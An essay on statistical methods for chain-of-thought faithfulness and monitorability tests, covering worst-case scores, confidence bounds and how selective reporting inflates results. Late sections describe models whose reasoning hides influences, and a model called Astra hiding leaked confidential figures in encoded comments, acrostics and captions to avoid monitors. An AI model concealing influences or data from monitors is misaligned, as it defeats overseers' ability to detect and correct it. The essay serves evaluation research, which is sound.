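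*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in realistic ways. It usually scores a model on its worst group when the groups were present in training, and on its average when the test domains are new, such as a hospital absent from training. One model identified land use correctly in 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, so its score is 32.8%. For product reviews by thousands of people, *WILDS* uses the 10th percentile of accuracy per reviewer, because the model's accuracy on the single worst reviewer could be very low by chance if that person has few reviews.

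A low minimum does not show why the condition is hard. Koh and colleagues give the example of a program that detects wheat heads. It may do worse on North American fields because it was trained on European ones, or because the wheat there grows more densely and would be difficult for any program. Similarly, a low acknowledgement rate in Swahili could come from guessing or from the judge.

In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) use the minimum score across languages to choose between two multilingual models when each is better in some languages. Most researchers choose the model with the higher average, which treats a gain in English as making up for an equal loss in Swahili. Choudhury and Deshpande prefer the model whose lowest score is highest, a rule they derive from the philosopher John Rawls's principle of justice. If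 two models tie, the rule compares their second-lowest scores, and so on. They show that this rule also gives the safest choice for someone who cares only about the weighted average but doesn't know the weights, since the importance of each language may change after release.

The choice can matter a lot. On a test of identifying parts of speech, Choudhury and Deshpande report almost the same average for XLM-R (72.6) and MMTE (72.3), but XLM-R's lowest score in any language was 15.9 and MMTE's was 43.1. On a test of recognising names, all four models had a minimum below 4. The rule would pick MMTE because its minimum of 3.9 is 0.3 points above the next highest, although XLM-R's average is 7 points higher than MMTE's. Choudhury and Deshpande advise researchers to examine such outliers before applying the rule, since the test sets for those languages may be unreliable.

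The same rule would substantially reorder Young's models. With Sonnet 4 as the judge, Nemotron-Nano-9B is ninth of 12 by pooled rate (60.9%) but has the highest minimum, because it acknowledged every type of hint at least 54.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B falls from second to eleventh because it acknowledged consistency hints only 16.7% of the time, and Step-3.5-Flash falls from fourth to last because it acknowledged them only 13.9% of the time. But there were only 650 consistency cases, an average of about 54 per model, so chance could account for part of these differences.

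### Why the lowest observed score is too low

Chance lowers some observed rates and raises others, and a researcher who reports the minimum picks out the ones it lowered. The observed minimum can never be higher than the observed rate in any particular condition, including the one with the lowest true rate. On average, it therefore cannot be higher than that true rate:

E[min r_c] ≤ min F_c,

where E stands for the average over many repetitions of the study.

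If ten conditions all have a true rate of 70% and each is tested on 100 independent cases, the standard error of each measured rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or 4.6 points. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors below the centre, so the expected minimum is about 70 − 1.54 × 4.6 = 63%. The expected maximum is about 77%. A researcher would typically see a gap of about 14 points between the best and worst conditions, even though their true rates are the same.

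The error grows with the number of conditions and shrinks with the number of cases in each. With 50 such conditions, the expected minimum falls to about 59%. With ten conditions, it is about 56% if each has only 25 cases and about 68% if each has 1,000.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in common measures of the gap between groups, including the difference between the highest and lowest scores. For one measure, the variance of the group scores, they give the exact error:

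expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

Researchers can therefore subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance to get an unbiased estimate of how much the groups really differ. In the example with ten identical conditions, the observed variance would average 21 squared points, and subtracting 4.6² leaves about zero. The minimum has no equally simple correction, because its error depends on how far apart the true rates are.

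Bootstrapping, in which researchers repeatedly resample their data to see how much a result varies, does not solve the problem, because the observed rates already contain chance variation and resampling adds a second round of it. In the ten-condition example, the resampled minimum would average about 60%, further from the true 70% than the original 63%. Lum and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals often miss the true disparity for this reason.

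The error is negligible when one condition is far below the rest. Under Sonnet 4, the rate for consistency hints is 18 points below the next lowest rate, which is more than eight times the standard error of the difference if the cases are independent. Consistency's position as the worst type for the 12 models together is therefore not due to chance.

The minimum for a single model is less certain. Consistency was the lowest type for most models, so comparing their minima mostly means comparing rates from about 54 cases each. If all 12 models had the same true consistency rate of 35.5%, the lowest observed rate would average about 25%. Step-3.5-Flash is well below that, so its low rate is probably not all due to chance. The correction that Lum and colleagues describe gives a rough idea of how much chance contributes. The variance of the 12 consistency rates is about 176 squared points. If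 every model had 54 cases, sampling would account for about 42 of these, leaving 134, or a standard deviation of about 11.5 points in the true rates.

Those figures suggest moving each model's rate towards the average by 42 ÷ 176, or about a quarter of the distance. This would raise the rate for Step-3.5-Flash from 13.9% to about 19% and lower Nemotron's consistency rate from 58.1% to about 52%. The exact amounts would depend on the real number of cases per model. *SureMap* (2024) notes that an average over all groups is usually wrong for any particular group, but can still be the better estimate when a group has few cases, because it varies much less. However, the adjustment will make an unusually bad condition look better than it is.

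### Lower bounds for several conditions

To claim that a model is at least somewhat faithful in every condition, researchers need lower bounds on the true rates. For a single condition with n independent cases, an approximate 95% lower bound is r − 1.645·√(r(1 − r) ÷ n). This bound is too high up to 5% of the time. If researchers calculate five such bounds, the chance that at least one is too high can reach 25%.

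They can prevent this by allowing each bound only a 1% chance of failure. The chance that any of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so for K conditions and a total error of 5%,

P(at least one bound fails) ≤ K × (0.05 ÷ K) = 0.05.

This is the Bonferroni correction, and it holds even when the results in different conditions are related. For five conditions, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.326. The standard error for the 650 consistency cases is 1.88 points, so the bound is 35.5 − 2.326 × 1.88, or about 31%. The bounds for the other types are about 51% for sycophancy, 67% for metadata, 76% for grader and 78% for unethical information. If the cases are independent, researchers can state all five bounds together with 95% confidence.

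A claim about the minimum alone does not need the correction. Suppose researchers calculate an uncorrected 95% lower bound for each condition and report the smallest. The smallest bound is never above the bound for the truly worst condition, so it can exceed the lowest true rate only if that condition's bound is too high, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the researchers don't know which condition is worst. For Young's data, the smallest bound is about 32.5%.

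A similar calculation refutes the claim that the models, taken together, acknowledge every type of hint at least 60% of the time, with Sonnet 4 judging acknowledgment. The corrected upper bound on the acknowledgment rate for consistency hints is about 40%. The bound needs correcting because consistency hints were chosen for the test only after the results showed they had the lowest rate.

The cases in Young's study are not independent, however. All 12 models answered the same 498 questions, and the hints for a given question always pointed to the same wrong option. If one question has a wrong option that is easy to argue for, several models may switch to it and justify it without mentioning the hint. Those cases then carry less information than the same number from different questions. A common approximation is

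effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of cases per question and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same question. If the 650 cases came from 130 questions with five cases each, and the correlation were 0.3, they would be worth about 295 independent cases. The corrected bound would fall from 31% to 29%. Young's released data would let researchers avoid guessing, by resampling whole questions instead of single cases.

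These bounds also describe only the 12 models in the study. If the models were a random sample of reasoning models, the uncertainty would depend mainly on the differences between them and much less on the 650 cases. Their average consistency rate is 34%, and the lower bound for the average across all such models, at the same 99% level, would be about 24%. Young chose the models to cover a range of developers and sizes rather than at random, so the 24% bound is only illustrative.

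None of the bounds account for errors by the judge. Under the combined judge, the lowest corrected bound is about 57%, for metadata hints, so the choice of judge changes the bound by 26 points. That is far more than the effect of correcting for five conditions or making a plausible allowance for repeated questions.

### From tested conditions to new ones

Whether a bound applies to other conditions depends on how researchers chose the ones they tested. If they tested a fixed list, the bound covers only that list. Young's 31% applies to five hints with particular wordings, in English, on multiple-choice questions. Calling it the model's worst-case faithfulness without naming these conditions would be misleading.

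Researchers can say more if the tested conditions are a random sample. Suppose they test n conditions and then take another from the same source, and that the n + 1 conditions are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the results is as likely as any other. Each condition is then equally likely to be the lowest. The new one falls below the minimum of the first n with probability

P(new rate < lowest of the first n) ≤ 1 ÷ (n + 1),

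and the probability is smaller than this only if ties are possible. For the five hint types, the limit would be one in six, or 17%. For 11 languages, the number that Qi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues each tested, it would be one in 12, or about 8%. Bringing it down to 5% takes 19 conditions. The new condition also has to go through the same test, with a similar number of cases, because a small sample is more likely to produce a very low rate.

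That calculation concerns the next condition. A developer may instead want to know what share of all possible conditions lie at or above the lowest one tested. If the sample includes any of the worst 10% of conditions, at least 90% of the population lies at or above the sample's minimum. The chance that n independent draws all miss the worst 10% is 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% for 28 draws and 4.7% for 29, so it takes 29 conditions to be 95% confident. Making the same claim about 95% of conditions takes 59.

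Five sampled conditions would give only 41% confidence that at least 90% of conditions have rates above the lowest sampled rate, and 11 would give 69%. Researchers could reach 95% confidence with 29 conditions, but only if they knew the rate in each one exactly. If they have to estimate the rates, they can divide the 5% error equally between the choice of conditions and the estimates. They would then need 36 conditions, and the guarantee would apply to the lowest of the 97.5% lower confidence bounds.

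The languages and hints in published studies rarely meet these assumptions. Researchers tend to choose languages that have a translated test and in which models can produce usable answers. Both criteria favour languages with a lot of text, so an untested language is more likely than the formula suggests to fall below the tested minimum. Resck and colleagues' eight languages range from English to Yoruba, which helps in estimating a trend but does not make them a random sample. There is no list of hints to sample from, and anyone who adds a category to Young's will probably look for one that differs from the existing categories.

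Koh and colleagues had many domains for photographs from wildlife cameras and code from public repositories, and split them at random between training and testing, so they regard the domains as roughly interchangeable. But they chose their ten datasets because performance dropped in them, and left out realistic datasets where it did not. The average drop across the ten therefore overstates the drop a user should expect from a new dataset.

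Researchers could come closer to a random sample of languages by drawing them from a published list before checking which ones a model handles well. They would have to keep each language in the results even if the model gave few valid answers in it. They could sample hints from a specified procedure, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, but the guarantee would then cover only the hints that this procedure produces. Near-duplicates are also a problem, because 29 versions of a professor's opinion are not 29 independent draws from the influences on a model.

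An adversarial search looks for conditions where the model is unfaithful. It can prove that worst-case faithfulness is no higher than some figure, but failing to find such conditions doesn't establish a lower limit, because the search may have missed them.

The searcher must retest any discovery on new cases. If someone tries 200 hints on 20 influenced cases each, and every hint's true faithfulness rate is 70%, the lowest observed rate will be about 40% on average. On new cases, that hint's rate would be about 70%. A search can also find conditions that are real but irrelevant, such as a string of symbols that no user would type. Sagawa and colleagues give a related warning that training a model to withstand too broad a set of possibilities can optimize it for implausible ones. The searcher therefore needs to state which conditions are permissible before starting.

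### Objections to the minimum

Adding a condition can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a developer who reports the minimum has a reason to test as few conditions as possible. A developer who tests only English will usually look better than one who tests English and ten other languages, even if their models are identical. The comparison is unfair even if nobody intends to mislead, because the bias of the minimum depends on the number and size of the groups. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) makes this point about measures of disparity in general, and warns against comparing them across different ways of grouping people.

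Fixing the list of conditions in advance removes most of this incentive. If the list contains 11 languages and a developer tests one, the worst case over the list is unknown and its lower bound is zero, so leaving out languages no longer improves the result. Two models can be compared only on conditions that both were tested on, with similar numbers of cases. A developer can also raise the mean by adding easy conditions, which would leave the minimum unchanged. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject minima reported without a fixed list, but not to prefer averages.

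The minimum also depends heavily on chance, as the ten identical conditions show. The problem gets worse when researchers combine characteristics. Crossing 11 languages with five types of hint gives 55 conditions, so 650 cases would leave about 12 for each. Leaving out the smallest groups would make the minimum more stable, but Lum and colleagues point out that this can exclude people who are already marginalised. Here it would often exclude the languages with the least text, in which models are least tested.

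For anyone who wants a guarantee, lower bounds answer the objection, because a small sample then leads to a weaker claim instead of a spurious failure. For a best estimate, researchers can use the mean of the lowest fraction, which reduces the bias but does not remove it, because it spreads the effect of chance over several conditions. For the ten identical conditions, the mean of the lowest three would be about 65% on average, compared with 63% for the minimum and a true rate of 70%. A regression that uses information from similar groups can help more. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. The method's success depends on the small group resembling the others in the ways the regression assumes, which is in doubt when researchers are looking for an exceptional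 failure. Collecting more cases in the lowest few conditions is the better remedy where possible.

A stronger objection is that the minimum ignores how common each condition is. A model could score 95% in every language people commonly use with it and 30% in one that almost nobody uses, which would make its worst-case score 30%. That score is nearly useless for estimating how many misleading chains of thought the model will produce in a month. The right summary for that purpose is an average weighted by actual use, combined with how often outside influences change answers in each condition.

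But the weights for an average are often unknown, and the average does not describe any particular user. Someone who uses a model only in Yoruba gets the Yoruba rate, however few such people there are. The mix of conditions can also change after release, and only the minimum, of the four summaries, is a lower bound for every mix of the listed conditions. The pooled rate in a hint study does not reflect common use either. Young's pooled rate gives unauthorised access to an answer key five times as much weight as the model's own earlier answer because the answer key changed more answers in the experiment, although the model's own earlier answer is surely more common in real conversations.

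Developers who know roughly how people use a model can use the mean of the lowest fraction as a compromise. They can set the normal weights π_c to the estimated shares of use and choose α to reflect how far those shares might shift. With α = 0.5, no condition can count for more than twice its estimated share, so a language with 0.1% of the use could make up at most 0.2% of the score. That limit is reasonable for predicting total harm, but it would hide a complete failure for that language's speakers. The minimum over a fixed list, with its lower bound, would still reveal that failure.

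## How selective testing raises the score, and what a report should disclose

Reporting a model's lowest score across a list of conditions guards against selective testing only if the list stays fixed. Researchers also decide which cases to count, which judge to use, which result to publish and how to combine the numbers. Any of these decisions can raise a model's score without changing its behaviour. Choosing a judge after the results are in, or publishing only the best result, requires seeing the scores first. The other decisions can raise the score through the design of the test, even if no one intends it.

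### Leaving out conditions

Young published enough detail for anyone to recalculate the score with some hint types left out.

| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, combined judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 1,097 | 1,978 |
| Consistency | 650 | 231 | 446 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 1,070 | 924 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 2,198 | 2,281 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 2,565 | 2,856 |
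| **Total** | 10,276 | 7,161 | 8,485 |

With all five types, the rate under Sonnet 4 is 7,161 ÷ 10,276, or 69.7%. Without sycophancy and consistency hints, it is 5,833 ÷ 7,592, or 76.8%. No model has changed, and neither has any verdict. If w is the share of cases left out, x the acknowledgement rate among them and r the rate for all cases, then

increase = w(r − x) ÷ (1 − w).

The omitted types make up 26.1% of the cases and have a rate of 49.5%, so omitting them raises the overall rate by about 7.1 points (0.261 × 20.2 ÷ 0.739).

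A developer could drop these two types because they have the lowest rates, or a careful researcher could drop them because the judges disagree about them most. Cohen's kappa is at most 0.11 for these two and at least 0.35 for each of the others. Readers would see 76.8% either way. Under the combined judge, dropping the two types lowers the rate from 82.6% to 79.8%, so the direction of the effect depends on the judge.

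The rate ranges from 56.9% to 89.2% across both judges and the ten ways to keep three of the five types. It is lowest for sycophancy, consistency and metadata hints with Sonnet 4 as the judge, and highest for sycophancy, consistency and unethical information with the combined judge.

Young's total leaves out the 186 answers influenced by option order, a hint that adds no text for a judge to look for. This exclusion could have happened without any intent to raise the score. The overall rate under Sonnet 4 would have been 68.4% if none of those 186 chains had acknowledged the influence, and 70.2% if all of them had.

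### Leaving out cases

The hint test counts only cases where the hint influenced the answer, which were about a third of Young's runs with the five hint types in the table. This filter isn't meant to improve the score, but it can still make one model look more faithful than another.

Suppose two models each acknowledge 90% of the grading-key hints that change their answers and 40% of the professor hints that do. Each type of hint changes 100 of the first model's answers, so its score is 130 ÷ 200, or 65%. The second model has learned to resist professor hints, which change only 20 of its answers, while the grading key still changes 100. Its score is 98 ÷ 120, or 82%. The second model has fewer hidden influences (22 instead of 70), but it is no more likely to acknowledge either type of hint when the hint changes its answer.

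Filtering out invalid output can remove failures that the test should count. Suppose a hint changes 100 answers, 48 of the chains acknowledge it and 20 chains are empty. Dropping the empty chains raises the acknowledgment rate from 48% to 60%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, Astra produced empty or nearly empty chains more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI compared only non-empty chains of similar length on one set of health queries, Astra's short chains were no harder to monitor than Sol's. That comparison helps to explain why the models differ, but anyone who oversees Astra will also receive the empty chains, so the main score should include them.

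Unreadable answers can also exclude questions from the analysis. In Young's study, up to 58 of the 498 questions, depending on the model, had no readable answer in the run without a hint, so researchers cannot tell whether a hint changed the answer. These questions may be unusually hard or produce unusually long reasoning, so the remaining questions may not represent them, as with the missing outputs in Yoruba.

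Filters can also keep cases by chance, such as when a model happens to switch to the hinted option. OpenAI uses cross-fitting to reduce this noise. Cross-fitting generally means using one part of the data to select cases and another to score them, then swapping the parts. With 20 runs per question, researchers could use ten to find the questions on which a hint shifts the answers and the other ten to measure how often the model acknowledges the hint. A chance switch in the first ten runs would then not count again in the score.

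### Choosing the judge after seeing the results

A developer who has scores from Young's three judges can report 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6%. One who uses two judges still has to choose how to combine their verdicts. The rate is 89.6% (9,207 of 10,276) if an acknowledgement counts when either Sonnet 4 or the combined judge finds it, and 62.7% (6,439 of 10,276) if both have to find it. Both rules sound reasonable, so researchers need to choose one before they see the results.

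Honest attempts to correct a judge's errors can also raise the score. Suppose 100 of 200 chains acknowledge the hint. The judge misses 10 of them and wrongly finds an acknowledgement in 10 others, so the errors cancel and the measured rate is the correct 50%. A researcher then rereads only the chains marked as unfaithful, finds the 10 missed acknowledgements, and changes the rate to 55%. The new rate is too high because the researcher didn't check for chains wrongly marked as faithful. Rereading a random sample of both kinds of verdict would avoid this bias.

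The score also depends on which text the judge reads. On a set of health queries involving a patient's opinion, OpenAI reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its chain of thought, but easier to monitor from its actions and final answers. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often, while its chains of thought tended to give reasons that looked independent of it. The models Young tested did the reverse, mentioning hints far more often in their reasoning than in their answers. A developer could therefore make either kind of model look better by choosing which text to score.

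### Publishing the best of several results

Chance variation raises the highest measured rate as well as lowering the lowest. If ten conditions all have a true rate of 70% and 100 cases each, a developer who publishes only the best result will typically report about 77%, but new cases from that condition will average 70%. The same applies to ten equally faithful versions of a model. With 27 versions, the best result would average about 79%.

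This route requires someone to deliberately withhold the other scores, though that person may see it as ordinary model selection. The best documented example concerns a leaderboard rather than faithfulness. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google.

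To test the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling the organisers they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is unsurprising, but a developer could still have published the higher score and ranked above those four models. The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model with slightly different strengths, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap may reflect real differences in quality as well as chance.

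Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so their study does not show how much Meta gained. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which also submits models to the leaderboard. The identical copies are convincing evidence that the opportunity existed, but one pair is not enough to estimate the average gain. The study gives no evidence that any developer has selected faithfulness scores in this way.

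Testing many versions of a model and releasing the best one is sensible, but publishing the score used to choose it introduces bias. Retesting the chosen version on new cases would remove this bias. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once.

The same choice arises with repeated samples from a single model. Faithful@k counts a question as a success if any of k chains acknowledges the hint, while a stricter rule would require all k to do so. If each chain independently has a 70% chance of acknowledging the hint, at least one of ten will almost always do so, but all ten will only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the time. OpenAI uses the stricter rule in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. Astra passes for a given number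 of attacks only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A developer who reported faithfulness over ten chains would need to state which rule it used.

### Tuning on the test's hints

A model can learn to produce the sentences that a hint test looks for, which is why Hase and Potts also tested their models on unseen hints. This can happen even if developers don't train for the test on purpose. Young released the prompts, the models' outputs and the judges' verdicts so that others could check the study. A later model trained on that material may recognise the hints about the Stanford professor and the grading key, and its score on them will then be a poor guide to how faithfully it reports other influences.

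*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives some idea of how much training on similar material can affect a score. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. The experiment measured the quality of answers, not whether models acknowledge hints, which may be easier or harder to learn.

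Developers can also lose track of what they trained on. In its *System Card* (2025) for the model Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first wrote that, for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, it had trained only on the public training puzzles. It later corrected this in the change log, explaining that it had also trained on puzzles from the public test set after mixing the two sets and splitting them again. Anthropic replaced a chart of public test scores with scores from a semi-private set it had not trained on, so readers still had a usable result.

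OpenAI applied the same principle to a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half of the prompts in each evaluation came from an attacking model that had not produced any of Astra's training data. Developers could likewise take half of the hints in a faithfulness test from a writer whose hints were never used in training, and report the results for each half separately. They would need to keep the half from this writer private and replace it periodically, since repeated testing would gradually turn it into a tuning set.

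### Pooling so that easy conditions count most

In Young's data, grader hints and unethical information account for 59% of the influenced cases. They also have the two highest acknowledgement rates under Sonnet 4, so the pooled rate is above the equal-weight mean. The models' responses determined these weights, so no one had to choose them.

A developer can raise the pooled rate further by adding cases of an easy type. Suppose a second version of the unethical hint produced the same counts as the first. The pooled rate would rise to (7,161 + 2,565) ÷ (10,276 + 3,232), or 72.0%. The equal-weight mean would also rise, from 63.3% to 66.0%, if the two versions counted as separate types, but it would not change if they counted as one. The minimum would stay the same either way. Anyone who reports an equal-weight mean therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as a separate condition.

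### Hints chosen because models hide them

Selection can also make a model look less faithful than it is in ordinary use. From Young's data, a researcher who used only sycophancy and consistency hints would report a faithfulness rate of 49.5%, while one who used only the other three types would report 76.8%. Researchers have good reason to focus on hints that models often fail to mention, since they want to find failures before users do. But a rate based on those hints does not estimate the average across the influences that users introduce.

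How often unacknowledged influence occurs in use depends on how common the influence is, as well as how often the model acknowledges it. In 3,115 of the 29,880 runs with the five types of hint in Young's data (10.4%), the hint influenced the answer and Sonnet 4 found no acknowledgement. If one real prompt in 100 contained a similar hint, these hints would change about one answer in 1,000 without acknowledgement. Nobody knows how common such hints are in use, and real prompts contain many other influences, so the figure only shows how far a test rate can be from a rate in use.

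Selecting hints that an older model failed to acknowledge can also distort its comparison with a newer one. Suppose two models each have a 70% chance of acknowledging any given hint. A researcher runs the older model once, keeps the cases where it didn't acknowledge the hint, and gives them to the newer model. The older model scores 0% on those cases and the newer one about 70%, although rerunning the older model would also give about 70%. OpenAI warns of a similar problem in its jailbreak tests, which use prompts from attackers instructed to defeat earlier models. It therefore expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to have lower refusal rates, and it notes that the figures do not represent performance on real traffic.

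Adversarially chosen hints suit a claim about the worst case, but a claim about ordinary use needs hints or requests sampled from that use. If a report states how the hints were found, readers can tell which claim the score can support.

### What to disclose, and why

Researchers should fix the conditions, exclusions, judge and main summary before the first run, and publish the plan with a date. Without a dated plan, readers cannot reliably tell a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards. Young did not preregister *Lie to Me*, which describes a hypothesis that models would acknowledge subtle hints (metadata, grader and option order) less often than overt ones (sycophancy, consistency and unethical information). With Sonnet 4 as the judge, the pooled acknowledgment rate was 75.0% for metadata and grader hints and 65.8% for the overt hints, the opposite of the prediction. Young still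 calls the hypothesis partially supported because consistency hints had the lowest rate "as predicted", although the hypothesis lists them as overt.

Young's alternative distinction, between social pressure and rule-breaking, describes the results better. But it came from the same data, so it needs a new test. Mohammad and colleagues' preregistration was useful here because it let readers see which of their predictions had failed.

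A report should give the number of runs attempted and the number left after each exclusion. Young's study had 35,856 runs with hints, 29,880 after removing the option-order hint, and 10,276 after keeping only influenced cases. Readers can use these counts to calculate how much the excluded cases could have changed the result. The report should also count the model versions, judges and repeated runs that the researchers tried but did not report, since the bias from publishing the best result depends on how many there were.

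A report should give the number of cases as well as the rate for each condition. Readers can then weight the conditions by their own priorities and check whether one easy condition dominates the average. All the recalculations from Young's study depend on such counts.

Reporting the range of scores from different judges shows how much the score depends on the standard applied. Young also recommends publishing the full instructions given to each language-model judge, because a label such as "faithful" can stand for several criteria. The judge's model and version matter too, so a report should name them. Cost is rarely a good reason to use only one judge, since Sonnet 4 assessed all 10,276 cases for $48.99, or about half a cent each.

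A report should also give each model's scores under each judge. In *Lie to Me*, Young writes that the models' relative rankings remain stable across the two judges, but the paper prints both sets of scores, so readers can see that the rankings change.

A report should give the rate for the worst condition beside the average, with a lower bound. Across Young's models, that condition would be consistency hints under Sonnet 4, at 35.5% with a corrected lower bound of about 31%. Readers can then see where the model did worst, and the bound keeps them from mistaking a small-sample result for a guarantee.

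Researchers should list the relevant conditions they did not test, because readers may otherwise assume that an average covers them. Young tested only multiple-choice questions and acknowledges that models may behave differently when they write code, solve mathematics problems or answer open-ended questions. The list should separate conditions that researchers never tried, such as a language with no translated test, from those they tried and abandoned. If they dropped a language because most outputs were empty, they had already found a problem with it.

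### What developers publish

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published this unfavourable result on the day it released the model. The overview gives no rate, number of cases or list of conditions for the fall, so readers must look in the system card for the evidence.

The card's tests measure monitorability rather than faithfulness. A second model, the monitor, reads part of a run and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a change to the prompt influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², which depends on how often it catches the behaviour and how often it correctly finds none. If this is the square of the G-mean that Hase and Potts used, a monitor that catches 60% of the influenced runs and clears 95% of the others scores 0.60 × 0.95, or 0.57.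 This score cannot be converted into an acknowledgement rate, because the monitor may infer an influence that the chain never mentions or overlook one that it does.

In a test where a model completes a harmful side task while doing ordinary work, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol leaked the same confidential figures. Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods, such as acrostics and image captions. At one effort setting, Astra was easier to monitor from its actions because it hid the figures badly. OpenAI points out that this did not mean Astra had less intent to conceal them.

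Astra remained harder to monitor from its chain of thought on the queries about a patient's opinion and on a test of destructive actions, even when its reasoning was long. A change to the prompt shifted its answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that appeared independent of the change. This is the kind of unfaithfulness that hint tests are designed to detect. OpenAI could also report an acknowledgement rate from the same tests, which is the share of influenced runs whose reasoning mentions the change.

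Of the disclosures set out above, the card does best on fixed conditions and separate results. Most of the tests come from a suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025, and OpenAI had introduced three more with GPT-5.6, so OpenAI did not assemble the tests to suit Astra's results. The card reports scores separately by test and by length of reasoning.

OpenAI also compares the models at the same effort setting. At medium effort, Astra writes much shorter chains and scores lower on almost every test. Much of the gap closes when the chains are equally long, so publishing only the equal-length comparison would have made Astra look better. That comparison helps to find the cause of the gap, but users choose an effort setting, not a length, so the medium-effort result is closer to what they will encounter.

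According to the card, OpenAI does not report a result if a test has fewer than three runs with the behaviour in question, or if fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect from the change to the prompt. The charts by test include only tests with reportable results for both models at most effort settings. These rules explain why some results are missing, but readers would also need the number of exclusions to judge how much of the suite an average covers. A result based on only three positive runs is also very imprecise. Even if the monitor catches all three, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would catch is 29% to 100%.

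All the aggregate results come from one monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also the model OpenAI compares with Astra. It may interpret its own style of reasoning more accurately than Astra's, which would exaggerate the fall in monitorability. It could also have some of the same weaknesses as Astra and miss some evidence in both models. OpenAI varies how much of each run the monitor sees, but this does not replace a second monitor from another developer. OpenAI did examine individual disagreements by hand and discounted some of Astra's higher scores because they came from monitor or grader errors.

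OpenAI names the tests on which Astra remains harder to monitor, but it summarizes monitorability as an average across tests. It could adapt the stricter design of its jailbreak evaluation, which already uses held-out attackers and requires the model to withstand every attack. A monitorability version could use new types of influence and report the lowest score with its bound.

Anthropic's corrections to its Claude Opus 4.6 system card are an example of reporting a count at each exclusion, although they too concern capability. Anthropic reports in the change log that an improved check found more unintended solutions to problems in BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. For a single agent, it marked three such solutions as incorrect, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a group of agents, it found 11, removed the leaked answers and reran the problems. The agents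 still answered eight correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as incorrect would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

Anthropic published the counts and how it treated each group, so readers can calculate the effect of the alternative rule. It also disclosed that it had rechecked only the best-scoring set-up for the single agent, so the scores of the other set-ups may still include unintended solutions. A faithfulness report could use the same format for empty chains, unreadable answers and verdicts that a researcher later overturned.
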